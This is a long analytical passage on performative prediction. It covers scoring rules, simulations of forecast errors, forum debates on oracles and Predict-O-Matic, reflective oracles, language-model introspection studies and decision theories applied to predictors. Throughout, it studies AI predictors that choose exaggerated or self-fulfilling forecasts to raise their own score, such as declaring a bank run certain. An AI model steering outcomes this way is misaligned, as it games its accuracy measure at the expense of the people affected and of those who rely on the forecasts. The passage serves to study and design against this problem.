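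### Simulated worlds

To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with straight-line reaction functions. For two outcomes, they varied the slope from 0 to 1 and moved the self-consistent answer across the scale. Under both scoring rules, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of one half. At higher slopes the errors fell, as in the table above. Large errors also appeared at small slopes when the self-consistent answer was in an unfavourable place.

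They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic rule. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that all five would have if the predictor declared that outcome certain. If the predictor divided its forecast among several outcomes, the actual probabilities were the average of those sets, weighted by the forecast. They generated 1,000 worlds this way and discarded 52 in which the search for the best report took more than two minutes, leaving 948.

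The mean error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would produce an error of that size. Half the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. The mean distance from the self-consistent answer was 0.152. This distance and the error had a correlation of 0.96.

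The strength of the influence correlated surprisingly weakly with the error (0.31). The error tended to be larger when the self-consistent answer was further from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this correlation was somewhat stronger (0.41). This fits the formula, since a forecaster who is nearly indifferent between the outcomes has little to gain by moving probability from one to another.

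These figures describe the random worlds more than they describe any real predictor. Oesterheld and colleagues' fitted lines imply that, in the average world, a change in the forecast could shift the actual probabilities by up to 56 per cent of its own size. Few published forecasts have that much influence. The simulated reactions were also straight lines, which excludes panics that begin at a threshold and almost always leaves only one self-consistent answer. The two-outcome runs left out forecasts that make their own events less likely. The predictor knew f perfectly and always found the best report, which a trained system might not do. Oesterheld and colleagues call the setting a toy model and offer the results as an initial estimate. The simulations do show that, given enough influence, even straight-line reactions can produce errors of several points.

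### The choice among self-consistent answers

Even a predictor restricted to self-consistent answers would still favour some over others. The expected score for announcing a self-consistent p is G(p), and because G curves upward, the highest score always comes from either the smallest or the largest self-consistent p. In the bank run, where the self-consistent answers are 10, 60 and 90 per cent, no strictly proper rule gives 60 the highest expected score.

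Under a scoring rule that treats both outcomes alike, the best self-consistent answer is the one furthest from 50 per cent, because the outcome is least uncertain there. Other rules can favour one of the outcomes, as the deduction for a run did.

Oesterheld and colleagues extend the argument to any number of outcomes. A self-consistent forecast that is an average of other self-consistent forecasts is never the best of them. Suppose a poll-watcher can give candidate A an 80 per cent chance of winning, give candidate B an 80 per cent chance, or give each of them 45 per cent. Candidate C gets 10 per cent every time, and whichever forecast she announces will be accurate. The third forecast is the average of the first two, so she can always do better by announcing one of those, which makes the candidate it favours likely to win.

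A flat G would remove both this preference and the reason to be accurate. Its tangent lines would all coincide with it, so a misreport would earn the same expected score as an honest report. Under any strictly proper rule, therefore, some honest forecasts must earn a higher expected score than others.

### Tuning the scoring rule

The error formula suggests a remedy. If a rule's curvature is very large compared with its steepness, the error will be small whatever the world is like. An exponential curve has this property:

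G(p) = e^(Kp) / K

Its steepness is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K times that, so their ratio is 1/K at every probability. For two outcomes, the error is at most the influence divided by K, so a designer can make it as small as she likes by raising K. In the first example, setting K to 25 leads the predictor to announce 61.3 per cent when the truth is 60.3. The jump to 0 or 1 at slopes above one half also disappears, because the penalty for going too far grows faster than the gain.

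The drawback is that the rule penalizes some errors far more than others. With K = 25, it penalizes the same small misreport about 65 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. The penalty at 75 per cent is about 270,000 times the penalty at 25 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for precision in one part of the scale and a few cents in another. An AI trained under such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

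They also prove that some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable for any rule that keeps the error small for every reaction function up to a given steepness, including those that fall as the forecast rises. When the reaction function falls, the forecaster can make an event more likely by announcing a slightly lower probability. If she has a stake in the event, she will do so unless the rule penalizes the lower announcement enough. To prevent this, her stake has to grow by a fixed proportion over each short stretch of the scale, so it grows exponentially.

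For slopes up to 1 and true probabilities from 25 to 75 per cent, their formula implies that keeping the error below one point requires the largest penalty for a small misreport to be at least 7 times the smallest. This minimum ratio rises to about 1,100 for half a point and 29 million for a quarter of a point. The exponential rule is far more uneven than the minimum. To guarantee an error below one point over the same range, it needs K = 100 and a ratio of about 5 × 10²¹. A much more even rule may therefore exist for someone who can tolerate errors of a point or so, but not for someone who wants near-perfect forecasts.

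Tuning also does not remove the preference among self-consistent answers. The exponential curve rises as the probability goes from 0 to 1, so a predictor scored on it announces the highest probability it can make nearly true. In the bank run with K = 25, it announces about 94 per cent, and the true chance of a run is about 92.5 per cent. The mirror-image curve, which falls as the probability goes from 0 to 1, favours the lowest probability and would protect the bank. To choose between the curves, the designer has to know in advance which outcome she wants.

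With three outcomes, tuning the scoring rule cannot ensure even accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any given amount of influence, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. Suppose the way a forecast divides probability between candidates A and B affects candidate C's chances. A forecaster with a stake in C can then influence those chances by shifting probability from A to B, which hardly changes her honest score. She can't do this with only two outcomes, because there is no third outcome to influence.

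G is now a bowl over a triangle of possible forecasts, and the honest score stays the same along each of its contour lines. A rule could heavily penalize moves along these lines in some places, but not everywhere, because the lines cannot bend sharply everywhere. One of them must surround a circle of fixed size, and a misreport along a short stretch of that line loses little score. Oesterheld and colleagues build a world in which moving the forecast along that stretch shifts the outcome probabilities toward higher G.

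When the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to it. The proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the slope. At a slope of 0.25, this is 0.003, or roughly a fifth of a percentage point on each of two outcomes. The true minimum might be much larger, but the theorem alone does not show that every rule for three outcomes performs badly.

### Paying only for accuracy

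Later work by Boeken and colleagues extends these negative results to conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a jam on each of two roads. They prove that ordinary scoring rules don't guarantee correct answers in general, even when the forecast affects which road drivers choose but not what happens once they have chosen.

In one example, an event has a 50 per cent chance under one action and a 25 per cent chance under another, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score is −0.25. If she falsely gives the first action a 20 per cent chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and her expected score improves to about −0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) overcomes a related impossibility result by using several predictors.

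Boeken and colleagues also offer a way out for a single forecaster, which is to stop paying for predictability. If the person paying could subtract the event's unpredictability from the expected squared error, only the forecast's own error would remain, and it is zero at every self-consistent answer. She doesn't know the true probability, but she can estimate the difference without bias if she sees at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their formula reduces to a penalty of

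(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

whose average is exactly (p − f(p))². In the opening example, the expected penalty is zero for announcing 60 per cent and 0.0014 for announcing 65, so the predictor announces 60. In the bank run, 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all have an expected penalty of zero, and the score would give the predictor no reason to prefer any of them.

This does not contradict the theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues, which concern rules that score a forecast against a single outcome. It also works for more than two outcomes, where tuning fails. But the event must happen repeatedly under the same forecast, and people must react to that forecast in the same way each time. A traffic service could meet these conditions by issuing one forecast for many similar mornings. The newspaper could not, because it would see only once whether its forecast had ruined the bank.

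## Predictors that contain a model of themselves

In the bank run, the outcome-fixed predictor that predicts it will announce 50 per cent announces 47.6 per cent instead, and this mistaken prediction about itself makes its forecast wrong. A better self-model would remove the error, but it might also show the predictor how far its announcements move events. In 2012, users of the forum LessWrong discussed whether that knowledge is dangerous.

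### An argument from 2012

The discussion began with Karnofsky's (2012) post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, did not recommend donations to an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute overlooked the difference between tools and agents. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given their existing data. An agent then performs the action, while a tool displays the calculation to a person. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick anybody, because it contains no instruction to bring about a high value of P.

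Readers of the post raised the case of an oracle. One of them located its danger in a combination of two things: an oracle favours whichever answer is most likely to be correct, and a powerful one can work out what each answer would cause. It would then issue self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for what people want. Another reader replied that this would take a very specific design. The reply runs as follows:

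1. A system produces self-fulfilling prophecies only if it considers how its output will affect the correctness of that output.
2. A tool would more likely maximise correctness without conditioning on the act of giving the answer.
3. So the behaviour will appear only if someone specifically builds it in.

On this argument, a tool is an outcome-fixed predictor unless someone turns it into an output-conditioned one. The author made an exception for some questions where the answer given affects which answer is correct, so the system has to predict its own output. The argument doesn't apply to these questions if the system has an advanced self-model or uses timeless decision theory (on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its computation wherever that computation occurs). But the author expected that designers would have to program these features deliberately too, and would rarely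 want to.

The first premise is too strong. An outcome-fixed predictor that expects to announce 90 per cent in the bank run will announce it, and probably ruin the bank, without any such calculation. Only a predictor that prefers one announcement to another because of its effects needs that calculation.

The idea of a tool supports the second premise less than it seems to. By Karnofsky's definition, a tool searches for the action that maximises P and then merely displays it. A route planner can display a route without carrying it out, but a forecaster's action is the announcement itself, so displaying it carries it out. A forecasting tool in Karnofsky's sense is an output-conditioned predictor if P is the correctness of the forecast after people have read it, but not if P is only the fit between the forecast and a fixed set of data. The definition does not specify which P a forecasting tool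 would maximise.

### The replies

One reader disputed the claim that a predictor needs special programming to model itself. The reader argued that a predictor's behaviour follows from ordinary facts about the past, such as how engineers designed and installed it. A general predictor might therefore learn about itself as it learns about anything else, and it would have plenty of data. For example, a machine that read old newspapers and bank records could discover that alarming forecasts preceded withdrawals, and it could learn where the forecasts came from by reading the newspaper's contract with its software supplier. The claim's original proponent accepted this and said that going further would require looking at specific algorithms.

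The author still saw a practical obstacle, which was that the system would need its answer before it could work out how that answer affects its correctness. The critic replied that the system could instead calculate how accurate each possible prediction would be if the system made it, and then choose the most accurate. The output-conditioned predictor chooses its report in the bank run this way, so it never has to predict its own report beforehand. Only the outcome-fixed predictor faces the obstacle, because it does need an expectation about its own answer.

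The author also came to suspect that self-fulfilling prophecies could become a habit, because a predictor that started making them would learn from its past answers that it makes them, and would not stop. The bank-run curve shows which habits could last. Suppose the newspaper faces the same situation every month, and an outcome-fixed predictor always predicts that it will repeat its last announcement. If it once announced 90 per cent, it will keep announcing 90. An announcement of 100 will move down a little each month towards 90, one slightly above 60 will drift up to 90, and one slightly below 60 will drift down to 10. Evidence about past answers can therefore keep a predictor giving a forecast that ruins the bank, but it can't preserve the exaggerated forecast that an output-conditioned predictor would choose to improve its score.

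The author's remaining defence was that a system that searches over its own predictions is needlessly complicated. It would contain a powerful predictor that an engineer could have used on its own. The author called this argument speculative and did not want to push it far.

I think it is weaker than it looks, even for a program that engineers assemble by hand. Once a predictor can predict what happens if the newspaper prints a given figure, a few lines of code can try every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and keep the best. An engineer might innocently add them after noticing that the bare predictor gives 47.6 per cent when the true probability turns out to be 44.6. The result depends heavily on how the code defines "best". Searching for the smallest gap between the announcement and the resulting probability finds 10, 60 and 90 per cent, while searching for the highest expected quadratic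 score finds 100.

The author and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggests. Both thought a single number was unlikely to do much harm, though the critic was less sure about a system that issued a great many. The author had little doubt that a successful prediction machine would become important enough to affect the future it was predicting, and that maximising its accuracy would then be worse for people than pursuing a goal they endorsed. The author preferred a machine that reports as accurately as possible that the outcome depends on the forecast, but conceded that this report is also a choice of output and might not lead to the best future.

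### Predict-O-Matic

The argument revived in October 2019 with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an informal story by Demski. He used it to explore what he calls partial agency, in which a system pursues a goal through some of its effects and ignores others. Predict-O-Matic is a fictional general prediction machine whose training resembles gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce a system's errors. Demski asks whether a machine that learned only to predict well might end up manipulating the world.

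Two days later, Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered money for a convincing account of how such a machine would go wrong. He allowed that the machine could know a good deal about itself, and that its model of the world might include a thing called Predict-O-Matic that tends to make accurate predictions. But it would treat this thing like everything else and would not identify with it. Maxwell calls this dualist and compares the machine to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but has to learn about brains by observation. Identifying with the thing would require what he calls an ego, which he suspected would need special code. This is the 2012 claim that someone must build the behaviour in, applied to the machine's identification with its self-model instead of to the self-model itself.

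Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, answered that training would tend to produce the ego without any special code, because machine learning favours simple models. If the training data contain enough about the predictor that it has to model itself, the trained system contains the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its description of a machine that makes predictions. A system that uses one mechanism for both is simpler, so training should favour it.

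Maxwell objected that the data a model learns from are seldom about the model. He suggested that a compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that training keeps the model simple, not the data. In GPT-2, an early language model, engineers specified the general architecture, but training supplied everything about how the system makes its predictions, so a second copy of that information would make the model significantly more complex. Maxwell then granted that predicting itself might be unusually easy for the machine, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity. He pointed out that a network would do terribly if someone hid some of its internal weights and asked it to work them out from the others. Hubinger answered that a system can fail to understand its weights and still understand its own predictive process, and therefore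 its output, but the two did not reach agreement.

Hubinger's argument seems to me the better one about how a trained system would represent itself, if it has a reason to represent itself at all. A machine that uses one mechanism for "what I will say" and "what Predict-O-Matic will say" predicts its own output more accurately, which moves an outcome-fixed predictor towards self-consistent answers, but the shared mechanism doesn't make it compare those answers by their scores. The sharing also has to be partial, because a network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer can't fit a complete run of itself inside that computation and have any left for the rest of the world.

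Lukas Finnveden gave a different reply to the dualist machine. He argued that gradient descent selects models for accurate predictions, whether or not they are dualist, so if the predictions affect the data, it should eventually favour a model that can think about its own behaviour and find self-consistent answers. Maxwell pointed out that this holds only if the training data reflect the effect. Learning theory usually assumes that the right answer is independent of the learner's guess, even in models where an adversary studies the learner before choosing the questions. Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, would probably not behave this way.

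### How much a predictor can know about its next answer

Maxwell also argued, in defence of the dualist machine, that it can't know what it will predict while it is still working out the prediction, since that would require time travel. Demski replied in the comments on his post that it might know a great deal without knowing everything. A predictor can learn to guess its next answer fairly well even while its answers shift over time. If it starts to anticipate the shifts, and then to anticipate its own anticipation, its answers may change too fast for it to learn them in detail.

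Demski also described how self-fulfilling answers can arise when nobody is looking for them. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he is going to do, and tends to do what it predicts if he understands how to. At first the machine predicts him as it would anyone else, but the predictions make him a little more regular. The machine learns the new regularities, particularly which predictions work best as suggestions, and he becomes more regular still. Together they have carried out a search for a self-consistent answer. If the machine foresees some of this, it may skip ahead by doing part of the search internally.

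He therefore thought that much depends on whether the system explicitly searches for self-consistent answers. An explicit search has to choose among several answers, if only at random, and that choice gives the system a way to influence the world. Without such a search, the system might still settle on a self-fulfilling answer, or it might produce inconsistent answers forever. In the bank run, a program that lists 10, 60 and 90 per cent must have a rule for picking one, and whoever writes the rule decides whether the bank is likely to survive. If the program instead drifts to 90 per cent, there is no such rule to inspect.

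### The self-unaware predictor

One way to avoid any trouble that self-knowledge causes is to build a predictor without it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a self-unaware oracle, which would build a model of the world and answer questions from it without representing itself as part of that world or its answers as having consequences. He distinguishes an oracle from an agent by how the system uses its knowledge. If it applies its world model to its own output, and chooses that output partly for its effects, he counts it as an agent pursuing a goal. Its designers must then get the goal right, even if the goal is as simple as answering the question. He accepts a system that happens to model the effects of its output, as long as it doesn't use that information.

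That last allowance matters because it is hard to keep a predictor ignorant of itself. A general predictor that reads about the world will read about prediction machines, and deleting its name from the data would not remove the effects of its forecasts on bank deposits and traffic counts. Self-unawareness may not be enough in any case. Two predictors with no self-knowledge could each receive the other's latest forecast of a bank run. One forecasts 70 per cent, and the newspaper prints it. The other works out that a run now has a 71.8 per cent chance, and the newspaper prints that instead. The first then forecasts 73.8 per cent, and the forecasts keep climbing towards 90 per cent. A predictor that believes some other forecaster to be infallible can run into a similar problem.

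Modelling oneself and choosing by one's influence are therefore separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. An outcome-fixed predictor with a perfect self-model can predict exactly what it will forecast and what will follow, but has no preference between 10 and 90 per cent. A program that stored only a table of past forecasts and the events that followed them, and always picked the forecast with the best average score, would influence what happens to the bank without any model of itself, even as the source of the forecasts. The exception in the 2012 argument combines these two abilities. A self-model makes it easier for a predictor to account for its influence, but the predictor also needs a rule that ranks its possible answers by what would happen after each.

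### The regress

*Predictors as Agents*, another LessWrong post, considers a predictor that its developers consult before making decisions, such as whom to hire. They tell it to assume a particular decision and predict what would follow. A powerful enough predictor will learn that they do this, so its model of the world will come to include its own predictions. *Predictors as Agents* concludes that the predictor must then output a self-consistent prediction to be accurate, which leaves the problem of how it finds one.

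The direct way for a predictor to predict its own output is to simulate itself, but the simulated predictor then has to simulate itself too. A machine with limited computing power can't complete the series, because an exact copy needs as much computation as the original. If the predictor models its own limits accurately, it may run out of resources and fail to answer.

The predictor may also underestimate its resources. Each copy is then smaller than the one simulating it, and the first to fail may be near the bottom. In the bank run, the failed copy prints nothing, so the copy simulating it predicts the chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast, which is 30 per cent, as before. The next copy up works out what happens when the newspaper prints 30, and predicts 24.6 per cent. Those above it predict 19.5, 15.5, 12.7 and 11.2 per cent. Each layer moves the answer closer to the self-consistent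 forecast of 10 per cent, though no layer searches for it. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 70 per cent, the predictions would instead rise towards 90 per cent.

In the pandemic example, the layers' predictions never converge. With no forecast, policymakers do nothing and an outbreak is certain, so the lowest working copy predicts 100 per cent. The copy above it accounts for the social distancing that this forecast would prompt, and predicts zero. The next predicts 100 again. The final prediction depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even, and is wrong in both cases.

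### Two ways to avoid contradiction

The contrary box that Ismael describes needs a separate predictor whose predictions it can contradict. A predictor with a perfect self-model could fill both roles by predicting its own output and then producing a different one.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a consistent way to answer such questions. Their reflective oracle takes a program and a threshold, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above the threshold. The program can toss coins and consult the oracle. If the program always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above the threshold and no when it is below. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

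Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A generalization of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program at once.

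The policymakers in the pandemic example behave like the contrary program, so a reflective oracle would answer half the time that an outbreak is likely, and the outbreak would have a 50 per cent chance. That probability holds only before the oracle answers. If the answer is yes, the policymakers impose distancing and the chance of an outbreak falls to zero. The forecaster who tossed a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent had the same problem. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, although a sequence of approximations can converge on one. Where several answers are self-consistent, as in the bank run, different reflective oracles can give different answers, and the definition does not specify which to use.

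Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them day by day. A computer can run it, though far too slowly for practical use. The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market where simple trading programs buy and sell bets on the statements. The method sets the prices so that no trader whose losses are limited can make unlimited profits. Each trader must vary its purchases continuously as prices change, so it can't switch suddenly from buying to selling at an exact price.

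A statement can be defined to be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price stayed clearly below 50, the statement would be true, and traders would profit by buying it cheaply. If the price stayed clearly above 50, the statement would be false, and they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 cents. It may still fall slightly to one side, which settles whether the statement is true, but traders whose purchases vary continuously can't exploit so small a difference. The method also predicts its own prices with an error that shrinks over time, so its self-model becomes more accurate without its ever having to simulate itself in full. As with Brouwer's theorem, avoiding the paradox depends on a reaction that changes gradually, here the traders' reaction to the price.

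### What language models can predict about themselves

*Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence against the 2012 assumption that designers would have to put self-knowledge in deliberately. The researchers trained language models on examples in which they always chose the riskier of several options. The examples never described this behaviour in words. When later asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had programmed that description.

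It is less clear whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer could not get from its behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict simple features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, and trained a second model on records of the first one's answers to make the same predictions. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly just under a third of the time. The method failed on more complex tasks.

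Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reached a less favourable result in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. For each model, they measured the probabilities it assigned to pieces of text and separately asked it questions about the same text. If a model has private access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this. Binder's team had trained its models to predict themselves, while Song's team only asked questions, which may explain much of the difference.

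Both experiments compare a model's prediction with behaviour that the prediction can't affect, because the researchers obtain the behaviour from a separate prompt. They therefore measure self-knowledge while keeping f flat. To test whether a model also chooses answers for their influence, an experimenter would have to show its forecasts to people or programs that react to them, and see whether the model prefers an exaggerated forecast with a better expected score to an accurate one.

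## How causal, evidential and timeless decision theory treat a predictor's output

The 2012 argument that prediction tools are harmless does not cover predictors that use timeless decision theory. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts, so it applies to a predictor if we treat the report as an act and its expected score as the value of that act. Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory differ in how a predictor should calculate the expected score of a report it has not yet made.

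### Newcomb's problem and three rules of choice

Philosophers usually compare the theories on Newcomb's problem, which Naito and Shirado adapted for their experiments. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses larger sums, with $1,000 in box A and either $1,000,000 or nothing in box B, and its predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. As in the experiments, the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone.

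Evidential decision theory evaluates a choice by what the agent should expect after learning that she made it. If she learns that she took only box B, she should be 99 per cent sure that it is full, so she expects $990,000. If she learns that she took both, she expects $11,000. She should therefore take only box B. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice by what it would bring about. Her choice can't change what is in box B, so taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty.

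Timeless decision theory evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's whole decision procedure. The predictor made her forecast by working through a model of that procedure, so if its output had been different, her forecast would have been different too. The theory recommends taking only box B, and it gives each choice the same expected sum as evidential decision theory does.

To apply the theories to a forecast, let R be the report, C the result of the computation that produces the report, and S the score. Each predictor chooses the probability p that maximises an expected score:

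evidential: p = argmax E[S | R = p]

causal: p = argmax E[S | do(R = p)]

timeless: p = argmax E[S | do(C = p)]

The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate do(R = p), the predictor sets the report to p in its model of the world and recalculates everything that the report causes. It leaves everything else unchanged, including whatever normally causes the report. To evaluate do(C = p), the predictor sets the result of a computation to p and recalculates everything that depends on that result, including the outputs of other machines running the same computation and the forecasts of anyone who has modelled it accurately.

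Yudkowsky (2010) arrived at this approach in *Timeless Decision Theory* by adding computations to the networks that causal decision theorists use and representing the decision-maker as one of those computations. The forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the idea as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave the formula above for functional decision theory, which differs from timeless decision theory in ways that do not matter in the cases below.

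Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one calculator displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. The comparison also shows the theory's main weakness. A computation has only one possible result, so supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. Their formula needs information about what depends on the result of a computation as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a method for learning this comparable to Pearl's method for learning from data which events cause which.

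### The dispute over the three rules

Many causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Scoring rules are fair in the same sense, because the score depends only on the report and the outcome.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory by asking how the predictor could work. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, he thinks the agent should take both boxes. But he argues that the predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts, and the agent then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into box B. She should therefore take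 only that box, even under causal decision theory. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is right in every case, and proposes a third account.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a decision theory to do well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often rank the theories without defining performance. He measures a theory by the average result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the ranking then depends on how much the imposed theory changes the prediction. With the payoffs above, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory only if imposing it raises the chance of a "both boxes" prediction by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This measure suits predictors, because a company that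 installs one program on many machines is much like his policy-maker.

The table applies the three decision rules to constructed versions of the bank run, using the quadratic scoring rule. In these examples, the evidential predictor does not examine its own reasons, and the causal predictor in the second row correctly predicts its copy's output.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Timeless |
|---|---|---|---|
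| The newspaper prints the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The newspaper seals the answer and prints an identical copy's | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Nobody reads the answer, but a hidden fault affects both the answer and the depositors | 60% | 90% | 60% |

### When the newspaper prints the answer

If the newspaper prints p, a run has probability f(p). A causal predictor uses this probability because printing p causes the depositors' reaction. An evidential predictor uses it because its announcing p is evidence that depositors will react to p. A timeless predictor uses it because setting the result of its computation also sets what the newspaper prints. All three therefore maximise S(p, f(p)), as the output-conditioned predictor does, and announce that a run is certain.

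The three rules agree here because of a general result. Yudkowsky and Soares show that they give the same answer whenever an act is correlated with other events only because it causes them. A published forecast meets this condition if it affects the world only through its readers. Ordinary reasoning about cause and effect is therefore enough to make a predictor steer the outcome. The 2012 exception for timeless decision theory was too narrow, since a predictor that uses causal decision theory and weighs the effects of its published answers is just as dangerous to the bank.

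The evidential predictor can't work out what to expect if something it considers impossible happens, so its rule ignores any act with a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent with extreme enough beliefs about itself can therefore do anything. If the predictor is certain that it will announce 10 per cent, it has no other announcement to consider, so it announces 10. If it is certain that it will announce 37 per cent, it announces 37, even though the chance of a run is then only 32 per cent.

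A perfect self-model can thus stop an evidential predictor from steering without making it accurate. Causal and timeless predictors can still compare announcements they are sure they won't make, because the do-operator sets a report or a result to p no matter how unlikely p was.

### When the newspaper prints a copy's answer

Suppose the newspaper's staff run the program twice on the same data. They seal one answer until the outcome is known, print the other, and score both. To keep the inputs identical, they tell each copy that its answer is the sealed one, which is false for the copy whose answer they print.

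A causal predictor that believes its answer is sealed also believes that its answer has no effect on depositors. It therefore reports the chance of a run given the answer it expects to be printed. If it expects the newspaper to print 50 per cent, it reports 47.6 per cent. If it correctly expects the other copy to report the same number as itself, it must report 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Sealing the answer thus makes a causal predictor outcome-fixed without changing its program.

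A timeless predictor reasons that both copies run the same computation, so the newspaper will print whatever answer the predictor reaches. It again chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)), and reports 100 per cent. A causal decision theorist would object that the printed answer is already fixed at 100, so the sealed copy could score slightly better by reporting the true chance of 94.6 per cent. The timeless reply is that the newspaper would then print 94.6 as well, and the score would fall.

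The evidential predictor also reports 100 per cent, because learning its own answer would tell it what the other copy had answered.

The timeless copies score higher on Sjölander's measure, averaging 0.892, while causal copies that predict each other correctly average at most 0.820. But the causal copies' reports are exactly right. The timeless copies score higher because they make the run more predictable, which does not help a newspaper that wants an accurate forecast.

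The example depends on the false instruction. If the staff truthfully tell each copy which answer they will print, the published copy has its own causal reason to announce 100 per cent. The sealed copy predicts this and reports 94.6 per cent under any of the three theories. Timeless reasoning changes what happens to the bank here only if the published copy lacks the information that its answer has influence.

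In a version without deception, the staff tell both copies that a coin toss will decide which answer to print. Neal's argument about the simulated agent now applies, since neither copy knows whether its answer will reach the depositors. A causal predictor gives its answer half of its usual influence and takes the other copy's answer as given. If both copies start at 10 per cent and keep adjusting to each other, they settle on about 4.5 per cent, and the chance of a run is then about 8.4 per cent. If they start at 90 per cent, they move to 100. Uncertainty about which copy it is can therefore lead a causal predictor to exaggerate, even if it gives no weight to the other copy reasoning as it does.

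### When a hidden cause affects the answer and the outcome

Evidential decision theory disagrees with the other two when a correlation comes from a common cause. The usual example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. Causal and timeless agents smoke, but a simple evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

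A constructed forecasting case works the same way. A program forecasts the chance of a bank run in a town. It may answer only 30, 60 or 90 per cent, and nobody reads its answer until the outcome is known. In half of all towns, a fault in the computer network delays payments, which frightens depositors, and the fault also pushes the program toward high answers. The chance of a run is 90 per cent in towns with the fault and 30 per cent in towns without it. In past records, the fault was present nine times in ten when the program answered 90, half the time when it answered 60, and one time in ten when it answered 30.

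An evidential predictor answers 90. Learning that it had given that answer would lead it to expect the fault, and therefore to put the probability of a run at 84 per cent. Its expected score would then be 0.724, compared with 0.52 for answering 60 and 0.532 for answering 30. A causal predictor answers 60, because its answer can't create a fault and the probability of a run is 60 per cent whatever it reports. A timeless predictor also answers 60, because the fault disturbs the program's computation but does not run or model it, so the network would be the same even if the computation had a different result.

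If every copy followed the evidential rule, every town would get the answer 90, and the answer would no longer indicate a fault. Runs would then occur 60 per cent of the time, and the average score would be 0.34. Sjölander similarly argues that the lesion would have no effect on who smoked if everyone's choice came entirely from a decision theory and a set of beliefs that the lesion did not affect. The correlation in the program's records must therefore come from earlier copies that chose their answers in some other way.

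Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that an agent usually knows her own reasons. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, the tickle defence, in the 1980s. On this view, the lesion can influence a deliberate choice only by giving the agent an urge to smoke, which she can notice before she decides. The urge is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has taken it into account, smoking is no further evidence of it.

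The same reply applies to the forecasting program if it can detect the pull toward high answers. Suppose nine tenths of the programs that detect this pull are in towns with the fault. The program then puts the probability of a run at 84 per cent before it chooses an answer, and its choice adds no evidence. All three theories recommend 90, the permitted answer closest to 84. The reply depends on the program having access to its own inclinations. Results on introspection in language models are mixed and give little reason to assume that it does.

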